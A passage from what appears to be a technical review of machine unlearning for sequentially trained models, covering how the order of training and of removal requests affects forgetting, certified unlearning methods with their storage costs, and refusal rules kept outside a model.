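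Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. This was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, according to the paper's scores (its text gives 14). In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In the one-number example, the system that learned the 10 last fits it better, so its loss has a smaller gradient and its first step is shorter. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because some Llama models with almost identical predictions before unlearning still diverged. The effect matters less in practice than it might, since a bad update that came last is also the easiest to roll back.

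The order of training can also affect whether a model forgets only the targeted wording or other phrasings of the same answer too. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned two phrasings of an unsafe answer and a refusal in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the phrasings. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two. All six resulting models would pass a test that checks only the exact words to be forgotten.

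### What the theorem leaves possible

Yu and colleagues argue that an unlearning method for models trained in stages cannot simultaneously ignore the training history, use only gradients from the data to be forgotten, and achieve retrain equivalence. Their theorem does not rule out methods that use the data to be kept, certified methods with more access to the model or data, or training arranged in advance for removal, as in SISA.

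Gradient ascent can harm a model even when the retained data are available. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) studies methods that raise the loss on the data to forget while lowering it on the rest. The two sets are usually related, so changing the model's behaviour on one also affects the other. If the data to forget are a random sample, a model retrained without them should do about as well on them as on any new data, and pushing performance below that level harms the model in general. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, these methods could even produce a model further from the retrained one than the original was.

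A more basic obstacle is that a method with only the current model and the data to forget may lack the information to find the correct new model, whether or not it uses gradients. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, give the example of a learner that stores only the smallest number labelled positive. It produces the same model, 3, from the positive examples 3, 5 and 9 as from 3, 8 and 9. The correct model after forgetting the 3 is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the current model and the request are identical, so no algorithm can be right in both cases.

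Radić and colleagues prove that a model that supports up to m deletions of this kind must hold an amount of information about its data proportional to m. With a thousand examples drawn from a million possible values, the ordinary learner's boundary carries about 10 bits, while supporting a hundred deletions takes on the order of 1,000 bits. Training normally discards this extra information because prediction doesn't need it, so a developer who expects to remove data later has to keep it deliberately.

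### Certified unlearning in a sequence

Hu and colleagues, whose bound on fading influence appeared earlier, use such records to pursue certified unlearning, a mathematical guarantee that the published model is statistically hard to tell apart from a retrained one. The system adds random noise to the weights before publishing the model. For any set of possible published models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance above.) With ε = 0.5, for example, neither probability exceeds 1.65 times the other by more than δ.

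The amount of noise depends on γ, a proven upper limit on the distance between the weights before noise and the retrained weights. Each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of

γ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8 times γ. A method that gets closer to the retrained model therefore needs less noise, so the published model is more accurate.

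Hu and colleagues divide the final loss on the kept tasks into a part due to learning in sequence and a part due to unlearning. Because the penalty λ preserves both wanted and unwanted influence, the best value of λ for learning is generally not the best for unlearning.

The paper's simplest method, natural forgetting, relies on later updates to shrink the removed task's influence and adds enough noise to hide what remains. It doesn't correct the weights and needs no stored records, but it suits only old tasks. If each update halves the influence, removing the newest task takes about a thousand times as much noise as removing one from ten updates earlier. The unpublished weights, from which training continues, still carry the removed task's influence, but the paper also gives a stronger version that covers them.

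Their Hessian-based method (the Hessian is the matrix of curvatures) corrects the subtraction from the start of this section. During training, the system stores the change that each task made to the weights and the curvature of that task's loss. To remove a task, it multiplies the stored change by the factor for each later task that remains, then subtracts the result. In the one-number model, where the curvature is always 1 and λ is 1, it multiplies 4.5 by 0.5 and subtracts the correct 2.25. In a deep network the result is approximate, because the system measured the curvature during training that included the removed task.

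The records can be large. The researchers trained a small classifier with 419,684 weights on top of a pretrained image network. Its full curvature matrix would have about 176 billion entries per task, or roughly 700 gigabytes, so they used two approximations. Gauss–Newton, which estimates the curvature from the slopes of the network's outputs, stores about 42 million numbers per task, and the diagonal version stores one number per weight.

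A hybrid method reduces storage further. It corrects the weights only for tasks learned since the previous removal request, relies on natural forgetting for older ones, and then discards the records. The table compares the methods on 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100, with several removals during the sequence. The last column gives the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights before adding noise.

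| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Gauss–Newton | 269 | 5,679 | 0.0087 |
| Gauss–Newton hybrid | 265 | 2,232 | 0.0463 |
| Diagonal | 284 | 1,130 | 0.0094 |
| Diagonal hybrid | 278 | 1,114 | 0.0451 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 | 974 | 0.0835 |

The diagonal method looks like the best choice. It uses a fifth of the memory that Gauss–Newton does and comes almost as close to the retrained model. Its hybrid version saves only another 16 megabytes and makes the error almost five times as large. The hybrid would be more useful in a much longer sequence, because its storage depends on the longest gap between requests instead of the total number of tasks. With noise added, the Hessian-based methods had accuracy close to that of retraining, while natural forgetting was much more sensitive to how loose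 the limit γ was.

This is the most direct evidence that a developer can remove one past update from a system that learns in sequence. But training changed only a small classifier, and the theory covers a simple penalty on weight changes. Hu and colleagues leave replay and elastic weight consolidation to future work. Replay would be difficult to add because a replay buffer reuses the removed data in later updates.

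### Many requests, one after another

An unlearning step is itself an update, so its errors can carry over to the next update. These errors need not build up if the developer still has all the data to be kept and the loss has a single minimum. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* for regularised linear models such as logistic regression. After each deletion, their method starts from the current weights and takes Newton steps, which use both the gradient and the curvature to move towards the minimum of the loss on the remaining data. That minimum does not depend on the training history, so each step also corrects errors left by earlier deletions.

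One to three steps per deletion are provably enough, with high probability, even if people eventually delete a fixed share of the dataset. One step suffices if the system may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the model and the guarantee only has to hold for each published model separately. Three are necessary if the system may keep only the noisy published version and the guarantee has to cover the whole series of models. This result does not apply to deep networks, because they have many minima.

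Repeated unlearning in language models is much less stable. *FIT to Forget* (2026) used gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A single removal had little effect on the model overall, but over only 25 consecutive requests, accuracy dropped quickly on both the material to be kept and the material to be forgotten.

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two reasons for such declines. Each removal does some damage, and it also makes the model partly forget similar material that later requests will target, so applying the full unlearning procedure to that material does unnecessary harm. When they removed five sets of invented facts in turn, the model's confidence in later sets had already fallen before those sets were removed, and the model lost more general ability than when they removed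 each set from a fresh copy of the original model.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method uses a more careful form of subtraction, called a task vector. The developer trains a copy of the current model on the data to forget, which strengthens that knowledge, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the current weights. In the one-number example, training on the target of 10 again moves w from 4.75 to 7.375, a change of 2.625. Subtracting that change from 4.75 gives 2.125, far closer to the correct 2.5 than the earlier result of 0.25. Multiplying the change by 0.857 before subtracting it would give 2.5, but finding that multiplier requires already knowing the correct value. The method also includes adjustments that weaken the training on partly forgotten material and direct different requests to different weights. With these adjustments, the model kept over 95% of its general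 ability.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that giving each request its own weights does not fully separate the requests. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of two weights. One request lowers the first weight by 1 to suppress the answer, and a later request raises the second weight by 1 for an unrelated reason. The score returns to its original value, and the suppressed answer comes back. The paper proposes restricting each new update to directions that leave earlier removals largely unaffected, much like the projection methods for preventing catastrophic forgetting. On two standard sets of unlearning tests, this preserved more of the model's general ability without weakening the removals.

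### How much the order of requests matters

Yu and colleagues varied the order in which models learned, but the order of removals also matters, even when every model starts from the same weights. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed groups of classes from an image network in different orders and measured how far its outputs were from those of a retrained network. The most recent requests had the most influence on this distance. If two sequences ended with the same two requests, the typical difference due to the earlier ones shrank to 6.9% with one unlearning method and 10.2% with another. Later unlearning updates reduced the effects of earlier ones, just as later training does in the one-number model.

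When several removal requests are waiting, a developer could in principle look for the best order in which to process them. Eight requests can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but for a simple linear classifier, Wang and colleagues needed only eight trial runs to derive a sorting rule that found the best order in all three cases they tested. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Their main score is hard to use in practice because it compares the result with a retrained model, and a developer who already has a retrained model doesn't need to unlearn anything.

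A rule that needs no retrained model would be more useful. *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) proposes one for ordering the examples within a single request. Gradient ascent starts with the examples the model is most certain about and leaves the uncertain ones until last, which limits early drift in the weights. On image and text classification, this preserved more performance on the remaining data than a random order did. For requests about whole tasks, Hu and colleagues found that it helped if each request concerned only tasks learned since the previous request. When the same removals came in a more mixed order, the final error was about twice as large.

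Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested a method that calculates the part of a language model's weights responsible for a fact and subtracts it. The method's inventors had suggested that such edits could be combined in any order. Schessl removed facts about the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin from three small models. In one version, he calculated all the edits on the original model. In the other, he recalculated each edit after making the previous one. The final weights differed between the two versions by 61% to 71% of the total size of the edits. Swapping the order of two edits also mattered, more so for two landmarks in Paris than for unrelated facts.

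Some erased facts partly returned when Schessl removed other facts. In the smallest model, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 nats when he erased it, then fell to 4.85 after two more edits. The model's per-token probability for the fact therefore fell from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. The fact was easier to recover than it had been right after erasure, but the model was still very unlikely to state it.

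This single-author note covers only six facts, one edit strength and three models with at most 1.1 billion weights, one of which had barely learned the facts before editing, so its effect sizes are a poor guide to larger models. The finding that order matters is more reliable, because it appeared in all three models and agrees with the larger studies. Developers therefore have good reason to recheck old removals after every new one.

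### What a developer can do with the records available

A developer with the full history, including checkpoints, data and training logs, can redo the later updates without the bad episode or with a corrected version of it. This is the only general way to reach either goal in a deep network. If it takes too much compute, the developer can use stored weight changes and curvatures to apply the correction by Hu and colleagues, at least for a small trainable part of a network. For a ridge-regression layer on a frozen network, two running sums are enough.

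If only part of the training history survives, the best option depends on which part. If the developer has the data the model should still reflect but no checkpoints, Newton steps work well for linear models. For a deep network, the developer can train further on that data, which will weaken the fault but may not remove it. If only the data from the bad episode survives and its correct labels are available, training on the corrected data is safer than gradient ascent on the wrong version, because the corrected loss has a minimum where training can settle. Each method produces a new candidate model, which needs an acceptance test that covers the original fault, the knowledge to be kept and any earlier removals.

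A developer with no update history can still control what the system does with its faulty knowledge. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and keeps a list of refusal rules outside the model. A clustering program groups the material to be forgotten by topic, and a language model writes one readable rule for each group, after which the developer can delete the material. The system compares each question with the topics, and if it is close to one of them, a language model uses the nearest rules to decide whether to refuse. With two models, this system refused at least 93% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and under 4% of those in a general knowledge test.

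The order of the removal requests does not affect the list of rules, and the developer can undo a removal by deleting its rules. But the learned change is still in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the rules can access it, and it can still influence later training. Refusal also works only for faults that belong to a recognisable topic. It could block questions about a particular person, but it could not correct a colour bias that affects how a network classifies every image.
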